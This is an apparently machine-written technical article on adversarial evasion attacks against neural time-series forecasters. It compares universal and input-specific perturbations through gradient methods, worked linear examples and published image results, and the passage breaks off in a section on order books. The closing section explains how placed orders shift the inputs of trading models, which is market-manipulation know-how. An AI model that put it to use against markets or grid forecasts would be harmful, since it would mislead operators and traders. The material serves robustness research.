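# Universal and input-specific adversarial attacks on time-series forecasting models

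## Forecasting models and the two kinds of attack

Time-series forecasting uses a quantity's recorded past to predict its future values, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, the next move of a share price, or the traffic on a road in half an hour. Neural networks now make many of these forecasts. An adversarial attack on such a network is a small change to its input data, computed to make the forecast wrong.

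An input-specific attack computes a new perturbation for each input the model receives, while a universal attack computes one pattern in advance and adds it to every input. The universal attack is less precise, but an attacker can carry it out without any further computation and without seeing the data it will alter. Both ideas, and most of the algorithms, come from research on image recognition, where the aim is to make a network mislabel a photograph.

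NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, classes both kinds as evasion attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model without changing the model. Poisoning, which corrupts the training data or the model during training, is a separate subject.

### Windows, horizons and what the model predicts

A forecasting model rarely takes in the whole history. It reads the last $L$ recorded values, the input window, and predicts the next $H$ values, the horizon. If $z_t$ stands for whatever the system recorded at time $t$ (one number, or several when the model follows several variables), the input and the outcome at step $n$ are

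$$x_n = (z_n, \dots, z_{n+L-1}), \qquad y_n = (z_{n+L}, \dots, z_{n+L+H-1}).$$

When a new value arrives, the window drops its oldest value and adds the new one. A series of 1,000 hourly readings, with a window of 96 and a horizon of 24, yields 881 overlapping input-target pairs. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that the same reading therefore appears in many windows, which matters to any attacker who can falsify it only once.

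Some models forecast a number, such as 41.3 megawatts, which is a regression task. Others forecast a direction (up, down or unchanged), which is a classification task. Studies measure attacks differently for the two tasks. For direction forecasts, a study can count how many forecasts flip and report a fooling rate, the share of inputs on which the attack achieves its aim. A numeric forecast can be wrong by any amount, so studies usually report how much the average error grows, or set a threshold and count how often the error crosses it.

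Reported increases in error depend on which time steps are counted. *INTARG* (Tokgoz, Gungor et al., 2026) attacks forecasts of household electricity use and reports that the error grows by a factor of up to 2.42, with fewer than 10% of time steps under attack. The attacked error is calculated over those steps only, so the factor does not measure the increase over the whole stream.

### Perturbations and their budgets

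Write $r$ for the perturbation, an array of the same shape as the window $x$. The model receives $x + r$ in place of $x$. Without a limit on $r$ the exercise would be trivial, since an attacker could replace the data outright, and so every study sets a budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the three usual measures of size:

- $\|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i|$, the largest change to any single entry;
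- $\|r\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}$, the total size in the ordinary geometric sense;
- $\|r\|_0$, the number of entries that change at all. A perturbation with a small $L_0$ is sparse.

Limiting a perturbation's size on one measure does not fix its size on the others. In a window of 100 readings, adding 0.1 to every reading gives an $L_\infty$ size of 0.1, an $L_2$ size of 1 and an $L_0$ size of 100. Adding 1 to a single reading gives a size of 1 on all three measures. The two perturbations have the same $L_2$ size, but the first requires an attacker to control every reading in the window, while the second requires control of only one.

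The limit, usually written $\epsilon$, also has to be read against the scale of the data. Tokgoz and colleagues rescale their readings to run from 0 to 1 and illustrate an attack with $\epsilon = 0.05$, a twentieth of the range of the data used for scaling. In image research, the three measures approximate what a human would notice, though Carlini and Wagner decline to call any of them the best. An attack on a power or price feed may well have to evade an automatic anomaly detector instead. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) defines its attack budget in terms of such a detector, permitting only attacks that do not raise its false-alarm rate.

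### Computing a perturbation for one input

The input-specific attacker looks for the perturbation within budget that makes the forecast for this one window as bad as possible:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{\|r\|_p \le \epsilon} \; L\big(f(x + r),\, y\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y$ the true outcome, $p$ the chosen measure of size, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the forecast gets worse. For numeric forecasts, $L$ is typically the squared error averaged over the horizon. For forecasts of direction, it is the classification loss used to train the model.

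A neural network is too complicated for an exact solution. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a single-step approximation, the fast gradient sign method:

$$r = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each entry of the window, the direction in which a small change increases the loss. The method ignores the gradient's magnitude and moves every entry by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction. For a linear model, this is the best choice under an $L_\infty$ limit. If the model has $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though each change stays tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work. On handwritten digits,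 with pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon = 0.25$, one step gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

The obvious refinement is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this version, projected gradient descent, the standard test:

$$r^{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(r^k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x + r^k), y)\big)\Big).$$

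The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings the perturbation back to the nearest point within budget. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, the projection resets any entry beyond $\pm\epsilon$ to the nearer limit. The search starts from a random point inside the budget, and the attacker can repeat it from several starts and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses lay close together, without extreme outliers. Based on this evidence from image classifiers, they conjecture that no other method relying on gradients alone will find a much better perturbation.

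Su and colleagues report that early studies adapted these methods to forecasting by replacing the image with a window of readings and the classification loss with squared error, leaving the rest unchanged.

### One perturbation for every input

The universal attacker wants a single vector $v$ that works on most inputs, including ones that nobody has seen yet. For a classifier $k$, and for inputs $x$ that follow a distribution $\mu$, the two requirements are

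$$\|v\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big(k(x + v) \ne k(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The vector $v$ must stay within budget and change the model's predicted label on at least a share $1 - \delta$ of inputs, so $\delta = 0.2$ requires success on four inputs in five. A numeric forecast has no label to change, so the attacker can instead maximise the average loss over inputs, $\mathbb{E}_x[L(f(x+v), y)]$, within the same budget.

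For any given input, an input-specific attacker with the same budget could also choose the universal perturbation $v$, so an optimal input-specific attack with the same knowledge and aim always does at least as well as a universal one. If the universal attack does better in an experiment, either the input-specific search did not find the best perturbation or the two attackers worked under different conditions.

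The definition and the first algorithm come from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, a paper on image classifiers that appeared at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2017. The algorithm builds $v$ up from a sample of images:

1. Start with $v = 0$.
2. Take the next image $x_i$ and check whether $v$ already changes its label. If it does, move on.
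3. If not, find the smallest extra push $\Delta v_i$, in $L_2$ size, that carries $x_i + v$ over the boundary into a different label.
4. Add the push to $v$, and project the sum back into the budget.
5. Go through the sample again and again until $v$ changes the label of at least a share $1 - \delta$ of its images.

The procedure searches for a universal perturbation that is small enough, not the smallest one. Many such perturbations exist, and shuffling the order of the images produced clearly different ones for the same network.

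Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed $v$ from 10,000 images and tested it on 50,000 others from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They capped the change to each pixel value at 10; the largest pixel value in an image averages about 250. The fooling rate here is the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was right.

| Network | Images used to compute $v$ | Unseen images |
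|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% |

These networks are about a decade old, so the exact percentages matter less now than the small gap between the two columns. That gap shows the vector exploits something about the network that holds across images. Even a sample of 500 images, fewer than one per class, gave a vector that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of unseen images. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) lists universal attacks beyond image classification, on text, speech recognition and depth estimation, which is a regression task. NIST also reports that researchers found one against a commercial malware detector.

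### Random noise as the minimum control

Any change to the input changes the output somewhat, so a study has to compare a perturbation with random noise of the same size to show that its design causes the damage. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made this comparison on CaffeNet with an $L_2$ limit of 2,000. Their universal vector fooled the network on 85% of images, while random vectors of the same size fooled it on 10%. They estimated that noise would have to be at least ten times larger to fool the network on a typical image.

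The linear model explains the gap. Zero-mean noise pushes some entries in the harmful direction and others in the harmless one, so its expected effect on a weighted sum is zero, as Goodfellow and colleagues note.

Random noise used for comparison with an attack has to match its size in more than one measure. Noise drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ stays within the same $L_\infty$ limit as a gradient-sign attack, but its $L_2$ size is typically about 58% as large. Setting each entry to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ by coin toss matches both measures, so it is the fairer comparison for an attack that changes every entry by the full $\epsilon$.

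### Targeted and untargeted attacks

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to cause any wrong output, or the largest error. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses an output $t$ and minimises the distance between $f(x + r)$ and $t$, which reverses the sign in the gradient step.

Attacks on numeric forecasts can have quite specific targets. In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (2020), the target is an electricity-consumption forecast 50% above or below the model's original forecast. *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (2019) describes an attacker who picks dates and a desired forecast for each. *FABLE* (2025), on weather models, confines the false forecast to a chosen region and separately scores how well the forecast matches the target inside and outside that region.

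### What the attacker knows

It matters whether an attacker knows the model, the current input, the rest of the window, and the true outcome. An attacker can know any of these without knowing the others.

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can use them to compute gradients. NIST regards this as a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing against the worst case. A transfer attacker trains a substitute model, computes the perturbation on it, and applies that perturbation to the unknown model. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019), the attacker has only a historical dataset with the same variables as the real training data, yet false temperatures computed on the substitute still cause large errors in the real electricity forecast. Attacks usually weaken when transferred. A digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had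 trained to resist attacks kept an accuracy of more than 89% against the strongest white-box attacks and more than 95% against transfer attacks. Universal perturbations also transfer, to varying degrees: the one computed for VGG-19 fooled the other five networks on 54% to 74% of images, and the one for GoogLeNet on 39% to 46%.

An input-specific attacker has to see the current input, compute an altered version and deliver it before the model reads the data. A universal attacker doesn't have to do this during the attack, but normally needs a sample of similar data beforehand. The survey by Chaubey and colleagues also covers methods that need only the model and no data.

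An image is available all at once, but a data feed arrives one reading at a time. When an attacker falsifies the noon reading, the later readings that will share a window with it do not exist yet. *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models* (2022) calls an attack that uses these later inputs "clairvoyant" and treats it as an unrealisable ideal. Its realistic versions guess the later inputs, either by using a second network to predict the next few or by drawing at random from past data. An attacker may also lack access to past readings. Tokgoz and colleagues allow their attacker only a buffer of recent readings, arguing that operators keep full histories in secure storage.

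The standard attack objective includes the true future values $y$, which an attacker on a live feed does not have. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* deliberately keeps them in the objective to model a worst case. Knowing $y$ helps the attacker because it shows whether the forecast is already too high or too low. Suppose a clean forecast is off by 1 and the attacker can shift it by 1 in either direction. An attacker who knows $y$ always pushes the forecast further from it, so the error is 2. An attacker who has to guess the direction gets an error of 2 half the time and 0 the other half.

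An attacker can work around the problem by using the model's own clean forecast in place of the true outcome, as in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024). At the clean input, however, the forecast equals this substitute exactly, so the gradient of the squared error is zero and the one-step method returns no perturbation. The attacker therefore needs the random start of projected gradient descent. A targeted attack avoids this difficulty because the attacker chooses the target, so the formula doesn't use the true outcome.

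## Why one perturbation can work on many inputs: a small worked example

Seeing the current input helps an attacker only if the best perturbation changes from one input to the next. For models with a handful of inputs, we can work out by hand when that happens and how much the attacker gains. We can also separate seeing the input from knowing the true outcome, whereas the standard attack objective assumes the attacker has both kinds of information.

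### The basic inequality

Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of perturbations within budget. A universal attacker picks one member of $\mathcal{S}$ for all inputs and can raise the average loss to at most $U$. An attacker who picks a new member for every pair of input and outcome can raise it to at most $I$:

$$U = \max_{v \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x+v), y)\big], \qquad I = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{r \in \mathcal{S}} L(f(x+r), y)\Big].$$

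For every model, $U \le I$, because an input-specific attacker can always fall back on the universal perturbation. For any $v$ in $\mathcal{S}$ and every pair $(x, y)$,

$$L(f(x+v), y) \le \max_{r \in \mathcal{S}} L(f(x+r), y).$$

Averaging both sides over all pairs shows that the average loss under $v$ is at most $I$. This holds for every $v$, including the one that attains $U$.

The difference $I - U$ is what adapting is worth, but $I$ lets the attacker adapt to the outcome $y$ as well as to the input $x$. Consider an attacker who sees the window and has to average over the outcomes that could follow it:

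$$M = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{r \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x+r), y) \mid x\big]\Big].$$

Applying the same argument twice gives $U \le M \le I$. The attacker gains $M - U$ from seeing the input and a further $I - M$ from knowing the true outcome. An attacker on a live feed can expect at most $M$, because the true outcome hasn't happened yet.

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, prove $U \le I$ for image models and extend it to perturbations shared by a group of inputs. Each time the group size doubles, starting from one input, the greatest average loss falls or stays the same, but it never drops below $U$. A forecasting attacker could group inputs by hour of the day and prepare 24 patterns, one for each hour. This attack does at least as well as a single pattern, and the attacker still computes all the patterns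 in advance.

### A linear forecaster

Take a forecaster that reads four values and predicts

$$f(x) = 0.6x_1 + 0.3x_2 - 0.2x_3 + 0.1x_4.$$

The attacker may change each value by at most 1. The forecast then moves by

$$f(x+r) - f(x) = 0.6r_1 + 0.3r_2 - 0.2r_3 + 0.1r_4,$$

and $x$ has dropped out. With one entry to change, the attacker adds 1 to $x_1$ and raises every forecast by 0.6. With two, the shift is 0.9. Changing all four, with a minus sign on the third, gives 1.2. These are the largest possible shifts for any input, so an attacker who wants to push the forecast up gains nothing by looking at the data. Reversing all the signs pushes it down by the same amount.

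Random noise of the same size, $+1$ or $-1$ on each entry with equal probability, moves this forecast up or down by 0.6 on average, half as much as the designed pattern does. The difference is this small only because the window is so short. With 100 entries of equal weight, the designed pattern would move the forecast by 100 times that weight, and noise would typically move it by about 10 times that weight.

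### What the true outcome is worth

A shift in the forecast is not yet an increase in error. Let $e = y - f(x)$ be the clean error, and suppose that it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the input. The clean mean squared error is then 1. If the attacker always shifts the forecast up by $s$, the error becomes $e - s$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[(e-s)^2] = 1 + s^2.$$

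For $s = 0.6$ this is 1.36. An attacker who knows the outcome always pushes the forecast further from it, so the shift adds to the size of every error:

$$\mathbb{E}[(|e|+s)^2] = 1 + 2s\,\mathbb{E}|e| + s^2.$$

The average size of a standard normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, so $s = 0.6$ now gives about 2.32.

| Entries changed | Perturbation | Shift | Mean squared error, fixed sign | Mean squared error, sign chosen from the true outcome |
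|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 1.36 | 2.32 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.9 | 1.81 | 3.25 |
| 3 | (1, 1, −1, 0) | 1.1 | 2.21 | 3.97 |
| 4 | (1, 1, −1, 1) | 1.2 | 2.44 | 4.35 |

An attacker who knows the outcome does more damage by perturbing one entry than a universal attacker does by perturbing three, even though the first attacker uses the same perturbation on every input apart from its sign. An experiment that attributed the difference between 2.32 and 1.36 to input-specific attacks would therefore be measuring the benefit of knowing the outcome. Absolute error follows the same pattern, rising from 0.80 to 0.94 with a fixed sign and to 1.40 when the attacker chooses the sign from the outcome.

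Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, give the general formula. For a linear model with weights $w$ and a perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$, the worst squared error is

$$\big(|y - w \cdot x| + \epsilon \|w\|_*\big)^2.$$

The dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is the largest shift that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, it is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1.2 in the example. Under an $L_2$ limit, it is the ordinary length of the weight vector, about 0.71. Ribeiro and colleagues study adversarial training, in which a developer fits a model to deliberately perturbed data. The developer knows the $y$ in the formula because the outcomes have been recorded.

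A live attacker might try to predict the sign of the error from the input. This is impossible in the example because the error has the same distribution for every input, so $M = U$. Suppose instead that the forecaster is on average 0.5 too low on half of the windows and 0.5 too high on the other half, that its overall mean squared error is still 1, and that the attacker can tell the two kinds of window apart. Shifting each forecast by 0.6 in the direction of its average error then raises the mean squared error to $1 + 2(0.6)(0.5) + 0.36 = 1.96$. An attacker gains little from this against a well-trained forecaster, because training on squared error tends to remove errors that can be predicted from the input.

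### Forecasts of direction

If the same linear model outputs only whether its score is positive ("up") or negative ("down"), seeing the input helps an attacker even if they don't know the outcome. Suppose the scores follow a standard normal distribution. Adding 0.6 to every score flips only the "down" forecasts with scores between −0.6 and 0, which are 22.6% of all forecasts. An attacker who sees each score can lower the positive ones and raise the negative ones by 0.6, which flips 45.1%.

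A larger perturbation budget doesn't close this gap. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, point out that for a linear classifier with two equally common classes, an attacker can change the label of every input by moving it along a single direction, if the attacker can choose the sign for each input. An attacker who must add the same vector to every input can change at most half of the labels.

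The gap disappears when the attacker wants one particular answer. To get as many "up" forecasts as possible, both attackers add 0.6 to every score, which raises the share of "up" forecasts from 50% to 72.6%. How the two kinds of attack compare on direction forecasts therefore depends on whether a study counts changed labels or labels that match a target.

### Two regimes

Real forecasters are not linear, and an entry that matters on one day may not matter on the next. A simple example is a forecaster with two equally likely regimes. The forecast moves with entry A in regime 1 and with entry B in regime 2, with weight 0.6 in both cases. Another part of the input, which the attacker does not change, determines the regime.

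If only one entry can be changed, the universal attacker must choose it without knowing the regime. Adding 1 to A raises the forecast by 0.6 in regime 1 and has no effect in regime 2, so the average increase is 0.3. The input-specific attacker knows the regime, so it changes the entry that affects the forecast and raises it by 0.6 every time. If both attackers can change two entries, the universal attacker adds 1 to both A and B. Only one of these changes has an effect in each regime, but the forecast still rises by 0.6.

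Whether seeing the input matters in this model therefore depends on how many entries the attacker may change. The following comparison of different budgets assumes $m$ equally likely regimes, each relying on its own entry with weight 0.6.

| Budget | Universal, two regimes | Input-specific, two regimes | Advantage of the input-specific attack with $m$ regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of entries, each changed by at most 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | none |
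| $L_2$ size at most 1 | 0.42 | 0.6 | factor of $\sqrt{m}$ |
| One entry, changed by at most 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | factor of $m$ |

Under an $L_\infty$ limit, the attacker can cover every regime without weakening the effect in any of them. Under an $L_2$ limit, the attacker has to spread a fixed total over all the entries. A sparse attacker can't spread the change at all, so nothing offsets the drop in average effect as regimes are added. The input-specific attacker only needs to know the regime. If the regimes were weekdays and weekends, an attacker could gain the whole input-specific advantage by using a calendar to choose between two prepared perturbations.

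Now let both regimes rely on entry A, with weight 0.6 in regime 1 and −0.6 in regime 2. Adding 1 to A raises half the forecasts by 0.6 and lowers the other half by 0.6, so the average shift is zero. Changing other entries doesn't help, because they don't affect the forecast. An input-specific attacker can still raise every forecast by 0.6 by adding 1 to A in regime 1 and subtracting 1 in regime 2.

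This failure matters to an attacker who wants to push forecasts in a chosen direction, but it doesn't protect the model's accuracy. If the clean errors are as before in both regimes, a shift of 0.6 in either direction raises the mean squared error to 1.36. The fixed perturbation therefore raises the error as much as an input-specific one chosen without knowing the true outcome.

### When gradients agree

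For a small perturbation, any smooth forecaster behaves like a linear one whose weights depend on the input. If $g(x)$ is the gradient of the forecast with respect to the window, then $f(x+r) \approx f(x) + g(x) \cdot r$. Under an $L_\infty$ limit $\epsilon$, the largest average upward shifts are approximately

$$\text{universal: } \epsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[g(x)]\big\|_1, \qquad \text{input-specific: } \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|g(x)\|_1\big],$$

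where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries. The universal attacker has to work with the average gradient, in which positive and negative values cancel. An entry whose gradient always has the same sign loses nothing in the averaging, however much its size varies. When the attacker may change only $k$ entries, the $k$ largest absolute values replace the full sum. The universal attack then also loses effect whenever the identity of the most influential entries changes from window to window.

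Forecasting windows favour agreement across inputs because the latest reading is always the last entry, and in many series a higher latest reading implies a higher forecast. Objects in photographs have no fixed position. This argument comes from the structure of the data, though, and the experiments behind the geometric explanations that follow all used image models.

For a classifier, the normal to the decision boundary corresponds to the gradient. The decision boundary is the surface where the model is undecided between two labels, and the normal is the direction of the shortest path across it. In their original paper on universal perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the normals near many images into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the normals line up along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The singular values fell off quickly,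 so a few directions accounted for most of the normals. For a linear classifier with two classes, all normals lie along one line, just as the linear forecaster has the same gradient at every input.

*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) describes a similar test with the input-specific perturbations themselves. When their singular values fell off quickly, random vectors from the space spanned by the first five directions fooled the classifier on 36% of images on average, compared with 1.7% when the values fell more slowly.

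Agreement between normals is only part of the explanation. In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first model the boundary near each image as flat. They prove that if the normals lie close to an $m$-dimensional space, some perturbation of size proportional to $\sqrt{m}$ changes the labels of most images, provided that the attacker may choose its sign for each image. Random noise would need a size proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixels. For deep networks, however, $m$ is so large that the bound is far above the perturbation size attackers actually need.

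They then considered a curved boundary. If it curves towards most images along the same directions, a small step along one of these directions crosses it, so one fixed vector works without any choice of sign. To test this, they estimated the directions of strongest curvature from 100 images on LeNet, a small network, and drew random vectors from the space these directions span. These vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images, at a fifth of the size random noise needs to fool it on most images. The original algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to reach a similar rate, and vectors drawn from the space of normals did worse.

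A numeric forecast has no decision boundary, so these theorems don't carry over directly, but curvature plays a similar role. The second-order term in the expansion of $f(x+v)$ is the same for $v$ and $-v$, so if forecasts curve upwards along a shared direction, a perturbation along it raises them on average even when their gradients cancel.

Mummadi and colleagues compared how large a perturbation universal and image-specific attacks need. Their model assigned every pixel of a street scene to a category such as road or vegetation, and the attack had to make its output match a different, chosen scene at 95% of pixels. The universal perturbation they found changed pixel values by up to about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255, while image-specific perturbations needed a maximum change of a little under 3. Both figures are upper limits on the size needed, since a better search might find smaller perturbations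 that work. The universal perturbation was tested on only 16 images.

Mummadi and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that an image-specific perturbation can weaken existing edges, while a universal one can only add structure. On a load curve, the equivalent of weakening an edge would be flattening the morning peak, which requires knowing where the peak lies in the window. The gap also depends on how the model is trained. After training against perturbations shared by five images, the universal attack needed about 112 and the image-specific one about 6.

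They also note that a shared perturbation computed by maximising the average of the usual classification loss can cause extreme mistakes on a few images and none on the others, because that loss has no upper limit. They therefore cap the loss so that it stops increasing once the probability of the correct class falls below 0.2. Squared error has no upper limit either, so a universal attack that maximises a forecaster's squared error can likewise concentrate its effect on a few windows.

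### Perturbations from singular vectors

If many inputs share sensitive directions, an attacker can compute those directions directly, without pushing one input after another across a boundary as the original universal algorithm does. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, do this for a hidden layer of an image classifier. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to the input, so a small perturbation $r$ changes the outputs by approximately $J(x)r$. The attack looks for the perturbation that disturbs the layer most, summed over a small batch of images $x_1, \dots, x_b$:

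$$\max_{\|r\|_p = \epsilon} \; \sum_{j=1}^{b} \|J(x_j)\, r\|_q^q.$$

The solution is called a $(p,q)$-singular vector of the stacked Jacobians. For $p = q = 2$ it is the ordinary leading singular vector. With an $L_\infty$ limit, the search starts from a random $r$ and repeats the step

$$r \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_j J(x_j)^\top \psi_q\big(J(x_j)\, r\big)\Big), \qquad \psi_q(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\,|z|^{q-1},$$

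and finally multiplies the result by $\epsilon$. Storing the stacked matrix for 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19 would take about 30 terabytes. The method avoids this because it needs only products of the matrix with vectors, which standard deep-learning software can compute without ever forming the matrix.

For the linear forecaster, with the forecast itself in place of the hidden layer, $J$ is the row of weights (0.6, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1). If $r$ starts at (1, 0, 0, 0), $Jr$ is 0.6, and multiplying that by the weights and taking signs gives (1, 1, −1, 1) in a single step. Starting from (−1, 0, 0, 0) gives the same vector with every sign reversed. The two vectors score equally on the objective, which measures the size of the disturbance and ignores its direction. For the same reason, the method also works on the forecaster whose two regimes use entry A with opposite signs. It finds a perturbation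 that moves every forecast by 0.6, half of them up and half down.

Using 64 images and pixel changes of at most 10, Khrulkov and Oseledets reached fooling rates of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet50, measured across 50,000 images. In one test, they reached 56% with 16 images. They estimate that computing a perturbation with a fooling rate near 60% takes about a minute. In their setup, the original universal algorithm took about ten minutes with 128 images and reached roughly 20%. So few images can be enough only if the batch shares most of its sensitive directions with the other images. The fast gradient sign method is a special case of their method that uses a batch of one image and replaces the hidden layer with the loss.

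### The sparse version

*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) adds a limit on the number of altered pixels. Before taking signs, each step keeps only the $k$ largest entries of the sum and sets the rest to zero. The search starts with a larger $k$ and reduces it gradually, because it may otherwise settle on a poor choice of pixels. On the linear forecaster with $k = 1$, the method keeps the entry with weight 0.6. In the example where the regimes rely on A and B, with $q = 2$, the entry it keeps depends on the random start, and the other regime is unaffected.

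Kuvshinova and colleagues computed their perturbations from 256 images and altered 5% of the pixels. The dense attack in the comparison is the method of Khrulkov and Oseledets. The fooling rate is the share of unseen images whose predicted label changes under the perturbation.

| Image classifier | Sparse attack | Dense attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 94.8% | 35.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 89.1% | 34.3% |
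| InceptionV3 | 85.0% | 27.9% |
| ViT base | 52.5% | 26.0% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 15.2% | 13.5% |

The sparse attack may change a pixel by its full range, while the dense attack may change it by only 10/255 of that range. If every altered pixel changes by the maximum allowed, the $L_2$ norm of the sparse perturbation is about 5.7 times that of the dense one, so the table doesn't show that sparse perturbations are more efficient. In a further test, altering between 0.27% and 0.56% of the pixels was enough to match the dense attack on four of the networks, which reduces the $L_2$ norm to at most about twice that of the dense perturbation. Kuvshinova and colleagues list the large pixel changes as a weakness, since a defence could treat them as outliers and clip them.

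These results show that one sparse pattern can fool a network on most images. The comparison covers only universal attacks, so it does not measure how much more a sparse attacker would gain by choosing new pixels for each image. One of the patterns suggests why fixed positions can work. ViT, a transformer, cuts each image into a regular grid of patches, and the altered pixels in the perturbation computed for it lie along the borders between patches, which are in the same place in every image.

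### How much comes from the linear layers

The linear forecaster's weights determine its best perturbation, so finding it requires no data. Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, argue that something similar holds for many deep image classifiers. These networks alternate linear layers with simple nonlinear operations such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Such operations never increase the distance between two signals, so only the linear layers can amplify a perturbation. Yan and Tian prove that the whole network can amplify it by at most the product of the linear layers' largest singular values.

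The product is only an upper bound, and it can be much larger than the actual amplification. Suppose one layer doubles entry A and halves entry B, and the next halves A and doubles B. Each layer has a largest singular value of 2, so the bound is 4, but the two layers together leave both entries unchanged. Whether a single perturbation can exploit several layers at once has to be tested experimentally.

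Yan and Tian's attack searches for a perturbation that, as it passes through the network, lines up with the direction each linear layer amplifies most. It uses no images from the training data or any similar collection. With pixel changes of at most 10, it fooled AlexNet on 94% of images, VGG-16 on 93%, VGG-19 on 92%, ResNet152 on 65% and GoogLeNet on 60%. An earlier method that also used no real images had reached 88% on GoogLeNet, so the linear-layer explanation fits some networks much better than others.

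The attack also works with partial knowledge of the model, though less reliably than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a loss of only 4% when the attacker has half of the linear layers. In the detailed results, the rate falls by about four percentage points for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but from 93% to 67% for VGG-16 and from 92% to 79% for VGG-19.

Among forecasting networks, the theorem applies to plain stacks of linear or convolutional layers with ReLU. But gates in recurrent networks and attention in transformers multiply signals by one another, so how strongly these networks amplify a change depends partly on the input, much as it depends on the regime in the two-regime forecaster.

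## Price prediction from the order book

Published forecasting studies rarely compare the two kinds of attack on the same model with the same budget, as the worked examples did. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) comes closest, because it tests both on the same share-price data. High-frequency trading is automated trading on timescales too short for a person to step in. Its forecasting models are unusual targets because an attacker doesn't have to break into anything. Anyone who trades can place orders, and the exchange passes those orders on to every other trader's model.

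### The order book and its average price

A stock exchange keeps a list of unfilled limit orders, called the limit order book. A limit order to buy states the most a trader will pay for a share, and a limit order to sell states the least a trader will take. For each price, the book shows the size, the total number of shares that traders want to buy or sell at that price. When the best buy price meets the best sell price, shares change hands and the matched orders leave the book.

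Goldblum and colleagues used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. They took 100 snapshots a second, each with the ten best buy prices, the ten best sell prices and the size at each of these 20 prices. They then reduced each snapshot to one number, the size-weighted average price. With $p_j$ for the $j$-th listed price and $s_j$ for its size, this is

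$$A = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{20} s_j\, p_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{20} s_j}.$$

Take a small book with 500 shares at each of four prices: buy orders at \$8.99 and \$9.00, sell orders at \$9.01 and \$9.02. The average is \$9.005. An attacker who offers 200 more shares at \$9.02 raises it to about \$9.0064. In general, adding $a$ shares at price $p$ to a book of $S$ shares moves the average by

$$\frac{a\,(p - A)}{S + a}.$$

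Orders priced far from the average therefore move it most per share. An order also moves the average less when the book holds more shares. In a book ten times larger, the same 200 shares would move the average by only \$0.00015. No order, however large, can push the average past the order's price.

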